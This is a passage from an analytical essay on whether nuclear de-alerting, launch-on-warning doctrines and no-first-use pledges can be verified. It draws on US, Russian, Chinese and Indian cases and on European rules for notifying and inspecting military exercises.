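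Russia kept most of its mobile missiles in garrison, in shelters whose roofs opened so that crews could launch from inside. One proposal was to block the roofs, and another was to disable the launchers in a way that would take hours to repair. Inspectors would have had to visit often, and crews would still have needed a way to drive the launchers out and hide them in a crisis. The United States had no mobile missiles, so it could not offer the same concession.

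Removing warheads from submarines in port would have been similarly lopsided. Russia normally had only one or two missile submarines at sea and relied on others that could fire from the pier, while the United States would have kept its usual number at sea, fully armed. Inspectors could have checked the missiles, though, and a satellite might have been able to see into an open launch tube if the missile's nosecone was off.

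Blair and his colleagues proposed that American submarines remain on "modified alert", in which they were not ready to fire, while on patrol. The submarines already travelled to their patrol areas in that state. Keeping them in it would cost little and would not make them easier to find, but Karas could not identify a way for another country to verify it. Britain made a similar change in 1998, announcing that its submarine on patrol would need days of notice to fire instead of minutes, but other governments could not verify this either.

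Karas noted that a measure like this might still give a government more confidence that its own forces would not respond too soon to a false alarm. It would give an opponent no additional reason to de-alert. Much of the argument about verification depends on whether a government wants to prevent its own premature response or persuade an opponent to de-alert. It can slow its own launch procedures without proving anything, but it cannot expect another country to expose its forces in return for a change that nobody can see.

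One proposal offered a way to check that submarines were staying out of range. A government would name one of the other side's submarines, which would have to surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out to confirm that it was outside the forbidden waters, but would report its location to their own government only after an agreed delay. By then the submarine could have moved hundreds of kilometres, and the rest of the fleet would have remained hidden.

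A satellite could replace the observers if the submarine surfaced at a specified place and time. The place would have to be close enough for a submarine in permitted waters to reach in time, but too far for one that had been in forbidden waters. Choosing it requires a good estimate of the submarine's top speed, which is usually secret. Karas also considered a radio buoy, but he could not see how to guarantee that the named submarine had released it. Even if the technique worked, Russia could hardly have reciprocated, since its few submarines on patrol stayed close to home.

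Karas concluded that no measure convincingly met all five criteria. He was more hopeful about using some of the measures, especially warhead removal, to deactivate missiles already due for destruction. He also favoured better communication links and cooperation on early warning, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch without changing alert levels.

The Pentagon formally rejected de-alerting in April 1999. Assistant Secretary Ted Warner told Congress that many of the options were unverifiable, and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising in a crisis. For missiles in silos, then, American officials opposed even the steps that could be checked, because they thought a force that had visibly given up its ability to launch would be in danger.

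### The case for taking missiles off alert

Blair made the best-known case for de-alerting in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, a 1997 *Scientific American* article he wrote with two Princeton researchers, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel. They worried mainly about Russia. Its early-warning network had gaps, most of its submarines were in port, and its silos were vulnerable to accurate American warheads. Russian commanders therefore had reason to launch quickly if they thought an attack was coming, and the faster they had to decide, the more likely they were to act on a false alarm.

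Advocates often cited an incident on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Within minutes, officers had alerted Yeltsin to a possible American missile, and a few minutes later they established that the rocket was no threat. Bailey and Barish thought the system had worked properly, because the leadership raised readiness and then waited for better information. Karas thought a nuclear response had been unlikely in peacetime. He was more concerned about a similar alarm during a crisis, when leaders would already be expecting an attack.

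Blair and his colleagues wanted the United States to act first. It would withdraw its most threatening warheads, immobilise its Minuteman missiles, halve the number of submarines normally at sea and cut the warheads on each submarine missile to four. Submarine crews would also change their procedures so that preparing a launch took about a day. Blair and his colleagues argued that the remaining force would be ample for retaliation, and they expected Russia to respond by taking most of its own missiles off alert.

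Their plan relied less on verification than a treaty would. If the United States could retaliate whatever Russia did, it could risk moving first and see what happened. Still, Blair told the Senate in 1998 that any plan should "provide for adequate verification". Russia might also have wanted proof, but the plan reduced the threat from submarines partly through a change in procedure that Russia could not observe.

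In 2015, a commission chaired by General James Cartwright published *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* for Global Zero, an organisation that campaigns for nuclear abolition. The commission urged the United States and Russia to agree on a phased stand-down of the forces they kept on high alert, and to drop launch on warning from their operational plans immediately. For the longer term, it proposed an agreement under which every nuclear-armed country would refrain from putting its weapons on high alert.

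The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed a more modest step. Each Minuteman silo has a safety switch that maintenance crews use to prevent a launch while they work there. The United States would turn these switches to the safe position and leave them there, so someone would have to visit each silo before its missile could be launched. The step would cost very little because the switches already exist.

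Bailey and Barish objected to safety switches in general, arguing that crews could reverse them within hours, that a missile might have a hidden way around the switch, and that verification would be "virtually impossible" even under constant surveillance. Silo-door sensors would not help much if a crew could reach the switch through a maintenance hatch. These are good reasons for Russia not to rely on American switches. They matter less if the purpose is to stop an American president from launching land-based missiles on a false alarm, because the United States would know the position of its own switches.

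### The re-alerting race and exposed forces

Critics worried more about what would happen when relations deteriorated than about how a de-alerted force would behave in peacetime. Each side would watch for signs that the other was putting its warheads back. If one side could finish first, it might be tempted to attack while the other's missiles were still unusable. The slower side would know this and might act early. Karas accepted that this could happen, which is why he required that both sides take about the same time to re-alert.

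Bailey and Barish thought that the race to re-alert would begin well before any crisis. States would look for ways to re-alert faster and would have to rehearse, or their forces would be too slow when needed. The rehearsals would cost money and might lead crews to skip safety steps. They would also make inspection harder, because the early stages of a rehearsal and of real preparations for war could look the same.

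An American president might also hesitate to re-alert missiles in a crisis for fear of provoking the other side. Bailey and Barish saw this as a reason to expect that de-alerted weapons would stop deterring anyone. This warning is in tension with their other one, that governments would rush to re-alert. Both could be true if one government rushed while the other hesitated, which is the case that worried them most.

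They also pointed out that in a crisis the host might well regard resident inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their movements, so the other side would lose its view of the missiles just when it needed it. The host could also disconnect remote sensors. Either step would serve as a warning, but the other side could not tell from it whether crews were reloading the missiles or the host merely wanted foreigners out of its bases.

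The other main objection was that taking weapons off alert would leave them more exposed to attack. A missile that cannot launch promptly has to survive in its silo, and a depot full of warheads is easier to destroy than the same warheads spread over hundreds of silos. Submarines are normally safe because an enemy cannot find them, but they would lose this protection if they had to return to port for warheads or missing parts. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration kept the existing alert posture, arguing similarly that lower alert rates could give an opponent an incentive to attack before re-alerting was complete.

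Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man", because existing American and Russian plans to raise readiness in a crisis could already set one off. *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter published by Hoover Press, makes the point more strongly, describing existing postures as prone to "break-neck re-alerting". Kristensen and McKinzie add that a race lasting three months would be much safer than one lasting three hours, because leaders would have time to think and talk.

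This shows that keeping missiles on alert does not prevent a race, but not that de-alerting would always make one less dangerous. A country with some missiles already on alert can retaliate at once while it readies the rest, whereas a country that has de-alerted everything may be able to do very little for a period. The strength of the reply therefore depends on what would survive an attack during that period, which Kristensen and McKinzie tried to calculate.

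Kristensen and McKinzie first imagine two countries, each with ten missiles in silos and ten warheads on each missile. One country attacks with two missiles, aiming two warheads at every enemy silo. If each silo has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives, and its ten warheads could destroy ten cities. They conclude that no attacker could accept such a risk.

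They are surely right about a government choosing between attack and peace. The example is less reassuring in the case critics have in mind, where a leader is convinced that the other side is about to fire. That leader would compare a 40 per cent chance of retaliation with what looked like an almost certain attack, and might decide to strike first.

Their estimates for the real forces of 2012 are more persuasive. If both countries had taken every strategic weapon off alert and one had then attacked by surprise, about 37 Russian or 88 American warheads in silos would probably have survived. They calculated with a Pentagon computer model of weapons effects that 37 warheads aimed at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. American submarines at sea were a further safeguard, and the Defense Department told Congress in 2012 that, mainly because of them, even a considerably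 larger Russian force would have little or no effect on the American ability to retaliate.

An agreement with identical rules for both countries would not have given them equal reassurance. The United States could have tolerated a fair amount of Russian cheating because it had a large force hidden at sea. Russia had few submarines on patrol and depended on missiles whose locations were mostly known, so it had more to lose if the Americans cheated. It would also have had the harder job of checking, because much of the American force was underwater.

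Kristensen and McKinzie proposed starting with missiles that neither side would miss much. The United States would de-alert two thirds of its Minuteman missiles, and Russia would de-alert all of its SS-19s, an older type due for retirement. Inspectors would verify that the warheads had been removed and monitor them in central storage. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that this would reduce American warheads on alert from 921 to 660 and Russian warheads on alert from 893 to 700. Both countries would still have far more than they needed for retaliation, and they could find out whether the inspections worked before de-alerting anything else.

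A disagreement about what nuclear forces are for underlies the technical dispute. Advocates of taking missiles off alert want enough weapons to survive an attack to make attacking suicidal, and retaliation can come hours or days later. Many opponents also want to be able to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles early in a war, before it can use them, which requires launching quickly. No verification system would persuade these opponents to give up prompt launch.

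Opponents also suspected that de-alerting was a route to abolition. War on the Rocks' *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, a rebuttal of the Cartwright commission, describes it as a "stepping stone" to total disarmament. The suspicion had some basis, since Blair had told the Senate that standing down the weapons would demonstrate an American interest in eventually abolishing them. But the motive for de-alerting doesn't affect whether inspectors could verify it. General Eugene Habiger, who had commanded the American nuclear forces in the 1990s, came to support de-alerting after he retired. He argued that the decision was political and that neither technical difficulties nor the risks of re-alerting prevented it.

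### How many weapons are on alert

SIPRI estimated that around 2,100 warheads were on high operational alert in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. That is slightly more than Kristensen and McKinzie's figure of about 1,940 for 2012, made up of roughly 920 American, 890 Russian, 80 French and 48 British warheads. Kristensen contributed to both estimates, so they are reasonably comparable but not independent. SIPRI has also reported since 2024 that China may now keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

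Such estimates are much less certain than a treaty count. Kristensen and McKinzie could draw on fairly detailed public information for the United States. In 2012, 98 per cent of US land-based missiles were on alert, and four or five US submarines were on patrol within range of their targets.

The Russian figure involved more guesswork. In 1997 Igor Sergeyev, soon to be defence minister, said that two thirds of the land-based missile force could launch within a few tens of seconds. By 2009 the commander of that force claimed at least 96 per cent could. Retired Russian officers privately told Kristensen and McKinzie that the true share was lower, especially for mobile missiles. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated at least 90 per cent for the silo-based SS-18 and about 15 per cent for the mobile SS-25.

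Russian officials may also have meant different things when they called a missile "ready", and New START did not require them to tell American inspectors which crews were ready to launch.

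## Can a launch-on-warning doctrine or a no-first-use pledge be verified?

A state that plans to launch on warning and a state that plans to wait can have the same missiles, sensors and communication lines. Both want to learn of an attack quickly and to have crews who can carry out an order at once. Karas writes that when an alarm comes, commanders can launch a counterattack, ride out the attack, or assume the alarm is false and wait. He adds that if a force on high alert can also destroy the enemy's missiles, an outsider cannot distinguish it from a force built for a surprise attack.

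A treaty could in principle limit early-warning sensors. A state without early-warning satellites or radars cannot launch on warning, and large radars are easy to observe. But officers also use these sensors to recognise false alarms, so a state left with poorer sensors could be more likely to launch by mistake.

The two policies therefore differ mainly in their orders, which governments describe in carefully chosen words. In 1998 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, told Congress that the United States would "not rely" on a launch-on-warning strategy, but added that an adversary "could never be sure" the Americans would not strike back before its weapons arrived. Cohen evidently wanted the Russians to remain uncertain about an early launch, and an inspection that removed the uncertainty would have defeated his purpose.

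Russia's Igor Sergeyev had been more direct in 1997. He said that only the missile forces could strike back while an aggressor's missiles were still in flight, and that they had more than 90 per cent of the missions in such a strike. Neither government could check the other's statement.

Even the written orders might have misled an inspector. In an interview that Karas quotes, General Lee Butler, a former head of the American nuclear command, said that planners had instructions to destroy 80 per cent of the adversary's nuclear forces but could not guarantee this if the president chose to ride out an attack. Butler said they therefore "built a construct that powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch", though the president remained formally free to wait. An inspector would have had to study the war plans and drills as well as the policy, and the president could still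 have departed from all of them within minutes.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

American officials now face this problem with China. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military describes an "early warning counterstrike", which it considers similar to launch on warning. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the report's central sentence, which says that China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024. The sentence does not say what orders Chinese commanders have.

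The Pentagon based its assessment partly on things that satellites and other sensors can observe.

| Sign | What the Pentagon reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | They can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes | Whether China's leaders would act before an explosion |
| Large ground-based radars | They can probably confirm the satellites' alert | Whether the rules require both sensors to agree |
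| Three new silo fields | China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles | Whether the missiles carry nuclear warheads |
| Rapid test launches | Crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024 | Whether they were rehearsing a launch on warning or a quick reply after an attack |

Together, these signs are reasonable evidence that China could launch early. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an alert within four minutes would leave some time for a decision, and crews do not have to fuel a solid-fuel missile before launch. Silos also give their owner a reason to launch quickly, because an attacker knows where they are.

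The Pentagon called the missiles in China's new silos "very likely intended to support" a counterstrike on warning, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). It also described China's December 2024 launches as evidence of an ability that such a counterstrike requires, according to The Washington Times (2025). The launches do support that inference, but a state that planned to absorb the first explosions and then fire its surviving missiles would want the same ability. The silos are also ambiguous, because a large number of them forces an attacker to use up warheads whether or not China launches early.

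Outside experts have struggled to confirm even a physical fact like the number of loaded silos. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that he and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists regularly study commercial satellite images of the silo fields, but had not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's figure of more than 100. He thinks the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications.

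Warheads are even harder to observe. Kristensen (2026) believes that China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage and estimates, with "considerable uncertainty", that about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026. If he and the Pentagon are both right, most of the missiles in the new silos have no nuclear warheads and could not be used in a nuclear counterstrike at a few minutes' notice. A warhead inspection like those under New START could show whether the missiles carry warheads, but China has never accepted one.

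Experts also disagree about China's safeguards against false alarms. Korda thinks that, if the Pentagon is right, China's system will work much like the American and Russian ones, which use two kinds of sensor to confirm a warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably lacks this safeguard. They expect China to seek technical solutions instead of political or regulatory checks that could slow its response. An outsider would struggle to resolve this disagreement, because a state can own both satellites and radars without requiring both to detect an attack before it launches.

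Some Chinese experts share this worry. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2021 article in the Chinese army's newspaper that described false alarms in 1980 and 1983 and warned against automated retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces.

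The Chinese government has neither confirmed the American assessment nor answered it in detail. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of seeking a "pretext for speeding up the upgrade of US nuclear power", according to The Edge Singapore. Beijing has also described reports of a military build-up as efforts to "smear and defame China" (BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*). The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* finds that a Chinese government white paper falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim.

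### Retaliating only after a detonation

Alan Phillips and Steven Starr, two campaigners against accidental nuclear war, proposed a way around the verification problem. A government would order its forces not to retaliate until a nuclear weapon had exploded. Its missiles could stay on alert, so nobody would have to remove warheads or visit silos, and countries would not race to put weapons back on alert in a crisis. A false alarm could no longer start a war, because no explosion would follow it.

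Phillips and Starr argued that ending launch on warning needs no verification because each state gains by doing so alone. A government that stops launching on warning can no longer start a nuclear war by responding to a false alarm, whatever its rival does. The rival is also safer, even if its leaders don't believe the policy has changed.

The argument depends on what a state would lose by waiting through a real attack. Once enemy missiles are in flight, launching early does little to save the cities they are about to hit. An early launch is useful mainly as a threat, because an attacker cannot count on destroying missiles that may already have left their silos. A state loses little by waiting if enough of its weapons would survive the attack. For the United States, which has submarines hidden at sea, Phillips and Starr are probably right, unless the government insists on destroying most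 of the enemy's missiles early in a war, as Butler's planners did.

Russia is in a more difficult position because its forces are more exposed. Even so, Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that enough Russian warheads would survive a surprise attack to devastate American cities. A Russian leader who thought this was enough to deter an attack could also wait.

The command system may be more vulnerable than the missiles. If the first explosion killed the leaders or cut their communications, the surviving crews might never receive an order. A government could reduce this danger by arranging in advance for more commanders to be able to launch, but Karas warns that this would create more opportunities for unauthorised launch. A state that adopted the rule without protecting its command system might only replace one kind of accident with another.

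China's nuclear policy is close to a historical test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *'No First Use' and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) describes a Chinese posture of absorbing a nuclear attack before retaliating, which China had maintained since its first nuclear test without a treaty or inspections. A state can evidently adopt such a policy alone. But if the Pentagon is right about the early-warning counterstrike, Beijing is moving away from it. Its leaders may have decided that waiting was too dangerous as American weapons improved, or they may simply want an option they did not have before. Either way, the advantages of waiting were not clear enough to keep them from preparing an alternative.

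A state that intends to wait has a further reason not to prove it. An unsure rival must still allow for an early launch, so the state keeps some of the deterrent value of launch on warning without the risk of acting on a false alarm. Cohen's 1998 statement fits this reasoning well. Phillips and Starr therefore seem right that a state with secure forces can benefit without verification, but their proposal would not reassure anyone else. A country that waits is still exposed to the other side's false alarms, and its rival still has to worry about a deliberate first strike.

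### The Chinese, Soviet and Indian pledges

A state that launches on a false alarm has used nuclear weapons first, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating, so launch on warning is in tension with a no-first-use pledge. Gural reports in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* that Chinese officials consider the two compatible, although some others in China disagree.

On 16 October 1964, in the statement announcing its first nuclear test, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, writes that successive leaders have reaffirmed this pledge without revision. China has also promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.

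For decades, China's forces were consistent with its no-first-use pledge. Each missile base stored its warheads at a central site, and soldiers would have had to distribute them to the launch units and attach them to the missiles before a strike. Storing warheads this way delayed any launch and made them easier to destroy, so Mount calls it a "costly signal". A government that planned to strike first would have had little reason to accept these disadvantages. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the other side could probably have detected preparations for a first strike. Even so, many American and Indian strategists doubted the pledge.

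China's build-up since about 2020 has weakened this evidence. The United States now believes that China keeps part of its force at higher readiness, although many mobile missile units still store their warheads separately. In 2018 Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general, argued that China would have to greatly expand its arsenal before it could abandon no first use. Some American officials regard the expansion since then as a bad sign, but it does not prove that China is abandoning the pledge. A state might expand its arsenal so that it can strike first, or because it fears that a small arsenal would not survive an attack.

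The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) similarly treats the abandonment of no first use as a possible explanation of China's build-up, but not necessarily the most likely one. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, is more suspicious and suggests that Beijing may be moving beyond no first use. It cites American intelligence claims that China secretly conducted a low-yield nuclear test in June 2020 to develop new weapons, possibly including some for the battlefield.

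China repeated its no-first-use pledge in its 2026 submission to the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Zee News' *7 ठिकानों पर सीक्रेट कंस्ट्रक्शन, चीन में न्यूक्लियर साइट्स का सॉलिड एक्शन*. The Indian broadcaster also cites the Federation of American Scientists' view that there is little evidence that China has formally dropped it. A formal change would be easy to recognise, but American officials are more concerned that China might not keep the pledge in a war, such as if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces or command centres, or if an enemy occupied territory it claims. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of the American nuclear command, told Congress in 2020 that he "could drive a truck through" the policy.

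The Soviet no-first-use pledge illustrates the risk of relying on a declaration alone. Leonid Brezhnev made it in 1982, and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced it at the United Nations. Western governments did not believe it. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, cited the deployment of SS-20 missiles as evidence against it. In a top-secret memorandum in June 1983, the CIA said that Soviet plans for a war in central Europe would include an attempt to strike before NATO could use its own nuclear weapons.

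After the Cold War, Germany obtained military records from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The records contained plans to use nuclear and chemical weapons in Germany at the start of a war, even if NATO was using only conventional ones. This is a stronger claim than the CIA's, because the plans did not depend on NATO preparing a nuclear strike. Gural adds that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, believed in striking first and led the resistance to changing military doctrine. Russia formally abandoned its no-first-use pledge in 1993.

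The Council on Foreign Relations relies on a French diplomat's 1999 summary of the records, and Gural cites the Council, so the two accounts are not fully independent. A war plan does not show what a leader would have ordered, since armies prepare for many things that governments never approve. But the records are good evidence that the pledge did not govern the army's preparations. They became available because East Germany ceased to exist, which no treaty could provide for.

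India's 1999 draft nuclear doctrine promised that the country would not be the first to launch a nuclear strike, but the official 2003 summary kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack on India or on its forces anywhere. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Indian public statements usually omit this exception. The doctrine would allow a nuclear reply to a major chemical attack, even though that reply would be a first use of nuclear weapons. Before anyone could verify a treaty based on such pledges, its members would have to agree on what counted as a violation.

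### China's treaty proposal and Li Bin's argument

China has long urged the other nuclear powers to turn its no-first-use pledge into a joint treaty. In April 2024 Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state, reportedly said that Washington was open to considering the proposal. Dodge and Payne (2024), in *No First Use*, criticised her statement on behalf of worried allies. The United States promises to defend countries such as Japan, and the threat to use nuclear weapons first is part of that promise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were reportedly among the allies that opposed no first use when the Biden administration consulted them for its nuclear policy review.

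Russia is an unlikely partner too. Baev (2026) sees an apparent conflict between China's initiative and Russia's revision of its nuclear doctrine, which followed a debate in Moscow about readiness for a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 came with no plans for arms control talks, and Vladimir Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

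Critics in the United States often dismiss no first use as unverifiable. In *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible*, the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin (2024) replies that they misunderstand the purpose of verification, which is to detect violations. Verifying the nuclear test ban, for example, relies on detecting explosions, and members of a no-first-use treaty would similarly need to detect the first use of a nuclear weapon. Li thinks this would be technically much simpler than verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, where investigators may struggle to establish who carried out an attack.

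Li then separates verification from early warning. He accepts that a state might suddenly abandon its commitment and that other governments may not be able to predict this or respond in time. He considers this the real difficulty and proposes three ways to reduce it.

Li's treaty would ban weapons especially suited to first use. His clearest example is a nuclear landmine. If an enemy army is about to overrun it, its owner must either detonate it or lose it, even if the enemy has used only conventional weapons. Li would also ban neutron bombs, which produce more radiation and less blast and could be used against troops on a battlefield. Inspectors could check these bans as they check other limits on weapons.

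Governments would also have a place to discuss forces that worry them. They might ask why a rival had built low-yield warheads or raised the readiness of its missiles, and whether either step made first use more likely. The nuclear powers currently have no forum for such discussions. Li considers them valuable even if they produce no treaty, since they could reduce suspicion.

Finally, the treaty would prohibit governments and armed forces from threatening to use nuclear weapons first. A threat has to reach its target to be useful, so the target would know about the violation. A government would have to break or leave the treaty to make one, which would increase the political damage it suffered.

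Li suggests a main treaty with separate protocols on matters such as landmines and threats, so that states could negotiate the protocols one at a time. He cites chemical weapons as a precedent. The Geneva Protocol banned their use in 1925, and some states joined while reserving the right to retaliate. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt said the United States would not use them unless its enemies did so first. It kept this position until the negotiations on a complete ban in the early 1990s.

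### Detection after the first explosion

A nuclear explosion may come too late to serve as evidence that a state has broken a no-first-use pledge, because a first strike may destroy the weapons and leaders that the victim would need to respond. Detection of a secret nuclear test, by contrast, can meet the American standard of timely detection, because other governments still have time to respond before the tester can turn the result into a larger arsenal.

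Detection after the fact can still discourage cheating if it leads to punishment. But a country that suffers a nuclear attack already has every reason to retaliate, so a treaty would add little to the threat of punishment. A treaty might bring other countries to the victim's side, which could matter in a limited war that began with a single low-yield weapon, but much less in an all-out attack.

The chemical precedent shows that a state can follow a no-first-use policy for decades, and that a norm can be useful without inspections. But it has a similar weakness, because one chemical attack would rarely have stopped a major power from fighting on or retaliating, so misplaced trust was less dangerous.

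Li still usefully separates two complaints that "unverifiable" combines: that nobody could tell whether a state had broken its promise, and that nobody could tell in time. The first is mostly wrong for a nuclear attack, apart from disputes over wording or who struck first. The second is serious, and Li does not deny it, so his treaty has to be judged mainly by whether its additional rules would give useful warning.

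The ban on threats would help least against a surprise attack, which critics fear most. A state planning one would have no reason to announce it, so a lack of threats would not show that the state had ruled out an attack. The ban is better suited to nuclear blackmail, where one government wants another to believe that it might strike first. Even then, leaders could hint at nuclear use, and Cohen's parenthetical remark in 1998 shows how easily an official can worry an adversary without making a direct threat.

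### Inferring intentions from weapons

The ban on weapons suited to first use is more promising, because it gives inspectors something physical to look for. If a treaty member deployed nuclear landmines, the others would have good reason to doubt its pledge. Finding no such weapons would be less informative, since a state could still strike first with ordinary long-range missiles.

Many weapons fall between these cases. The Pentagon believes that China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Korda notes that the Pentagon considers the DF-26 missile and an air-launched missile precise enough to deliver them. China could use such weapons first against an invasion fleet or a military base. It could also use them to respond proportionately to a small American nuclear strike, which is the purpose the Pentagon suggests. An inspector who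 counted every low-yield warhead would still not know which use China intended.

Readiness is ambiguous in the same way. In *No first use of nuclear weapons is still a bridge too far*, Einhorn (2021) reports opponents' argument that as long as much of the American force can launch promptly, adversaries will assume that the United States might strike first, whatever it has promised. This seems right, and China's new silos create the same difficulty for Beijing. But a state would also want prompt launch if it planned to retaliate before its missiles were hit, so readiness alone is not proof that a pledge is false.

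Force structure is therefore most informative when it makes a first strike difficult. China's separately stored warheads were good evidence for its pledge because China could not have used them quickly, and attaching many of them would probably have been noticeable. But that evidence could disappear once China put the warheads on its missiles. Gural suggests a more lasting change, in which states would give up land-based missiles, or at least take them off high alert, and rely more on submarines. This would make a rapid disarming strike harder, and other governments could verify that silos had been destroyed. But both the United States and China are investing in new land-based missiles.

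The absence of a pledge is also poor evidence of a country's policy. The United States has always refused to promise no first use, yet Mount reports that most American defence officials consider first use virtually unthinkable, and that many believe the country already follows a no-first-use policy in practice. He proposes that the United States plan its operations so that a president never has to choose between using nuclear weapons and accepting defeat, which he considers easier and more consequential than issuing a pledge. This would require changes to presidential guidance, war plans and forces, but China could see very little of the guidance or the plans.

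## When have treaties verified what armed forces do?

Much of what armed forces do can be detected from a distance, even though their war plans are secret. An army on exercise fills roads and railways, a mobile missile has to leave its garage, and seismometers can pick up an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. Governments have made rules about all three activities and have had some success in verifying compliance.

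### Notice, observers and inspections in Europe

European governments began with modest promises about military exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania agreed to announce large manoeuvres in advance. They could choose whether to invite observers, and on Soviet territory the promise covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of the European borders. These confidence-building measures were meant to reduce misreading without limiting weapons. Davis described such measures as having "limited, although worthy, ambitions".

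The same 35 states went much further in the Stockholm Document of September 1986, which covered Europe as far as the Urals. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations for a year and a half, while NATO wanted specific measures that could be checked. Agreement came within reach only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept on-site inspection. A series of Vienna Documents later replaced the Stockholm rules and lowered the thresholds.

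| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size at which a state must give notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Size at which it must invite observers | No obligation | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| On-site inspection | No | Yes | Yes |

The Stockholm Document also restricted the exercises themselves. A state could hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed the exercise in a calendar sent to the other states by 15 November of the previous year. For exercises with more than 75,000 troops, it had to give notice a year before that. An army preparing a surprise attack might disguise the concentration of its forces as an exercise. Under these rules, any large concentration at short notice was a violation, whatever its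 purpose.

Observers could watch the main combat units and talk to their commanders. The host had to give the observers a map, a daily briefing and an account of each phase of the exercise, so they could compare what they saw with the notification. The host could still keep them away from sensitive sites.

Inspections dealt with exercises that a state had not announced. Under the text published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 1986), a government with doubts could request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The host state had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could dispute the government's reasons, but could not delay the inspection because of the dispute. It also could not close off areas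 where large exercises might take place, except for small military installations.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Foreign inspectors could therefore spend at most six days a year in the areas they chose. That was enough to check large exercises, because thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks cannot leave in 36 hours without being noticed. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that no state could now mass forces without "prompt accountability and mandatory onsite inspection". The first test came in August 1987, when American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

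### Staying below the threshold

A threshold gives governments a reason to stay just below it. In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held Zapad ("West"), a joint exercise that worried their neighbours. The two governments declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have obliged them to invite observers. According to NATO (2017), 10,200 of these were to exercise in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017*, an early Australian assessment, put the true total at about 48,000, based on open sources.

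The two figures may not describe the same thing. The Vienna Document's count covers the troops in a single activity under a single operational command. War on the Rocks describes how Russia typically holds other exercises nearby at the same time and attributes them to separate commands. Russia also mobilises troops well before the declared dates and keeps them in the field afterwards. An observer who counted every soldier correctly would still have had to establish who commanded them, which satellite images cannot show.

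NATO officials told the German broadcaster DW that Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991. The officials had an interest in presenting Russia as evasive, but such a long run of figures below one threshold is hard to attribute to chance. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution before one of its committees that called for lower thresholds. These would have exposed more small exercises, but would not have stopped a government from dividing a large one among more commands.

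Governments also wrote in an exception for snap drills, which test how well troops respond to an unexpected order. If the troops get no warning, their government need not notify other states until the drill begins. It need not invite observers either, unless the drill lasts more than 72 hours. The exception dates from 1986 and remains in the 1999 edition of the rules (OSCE, 2005).

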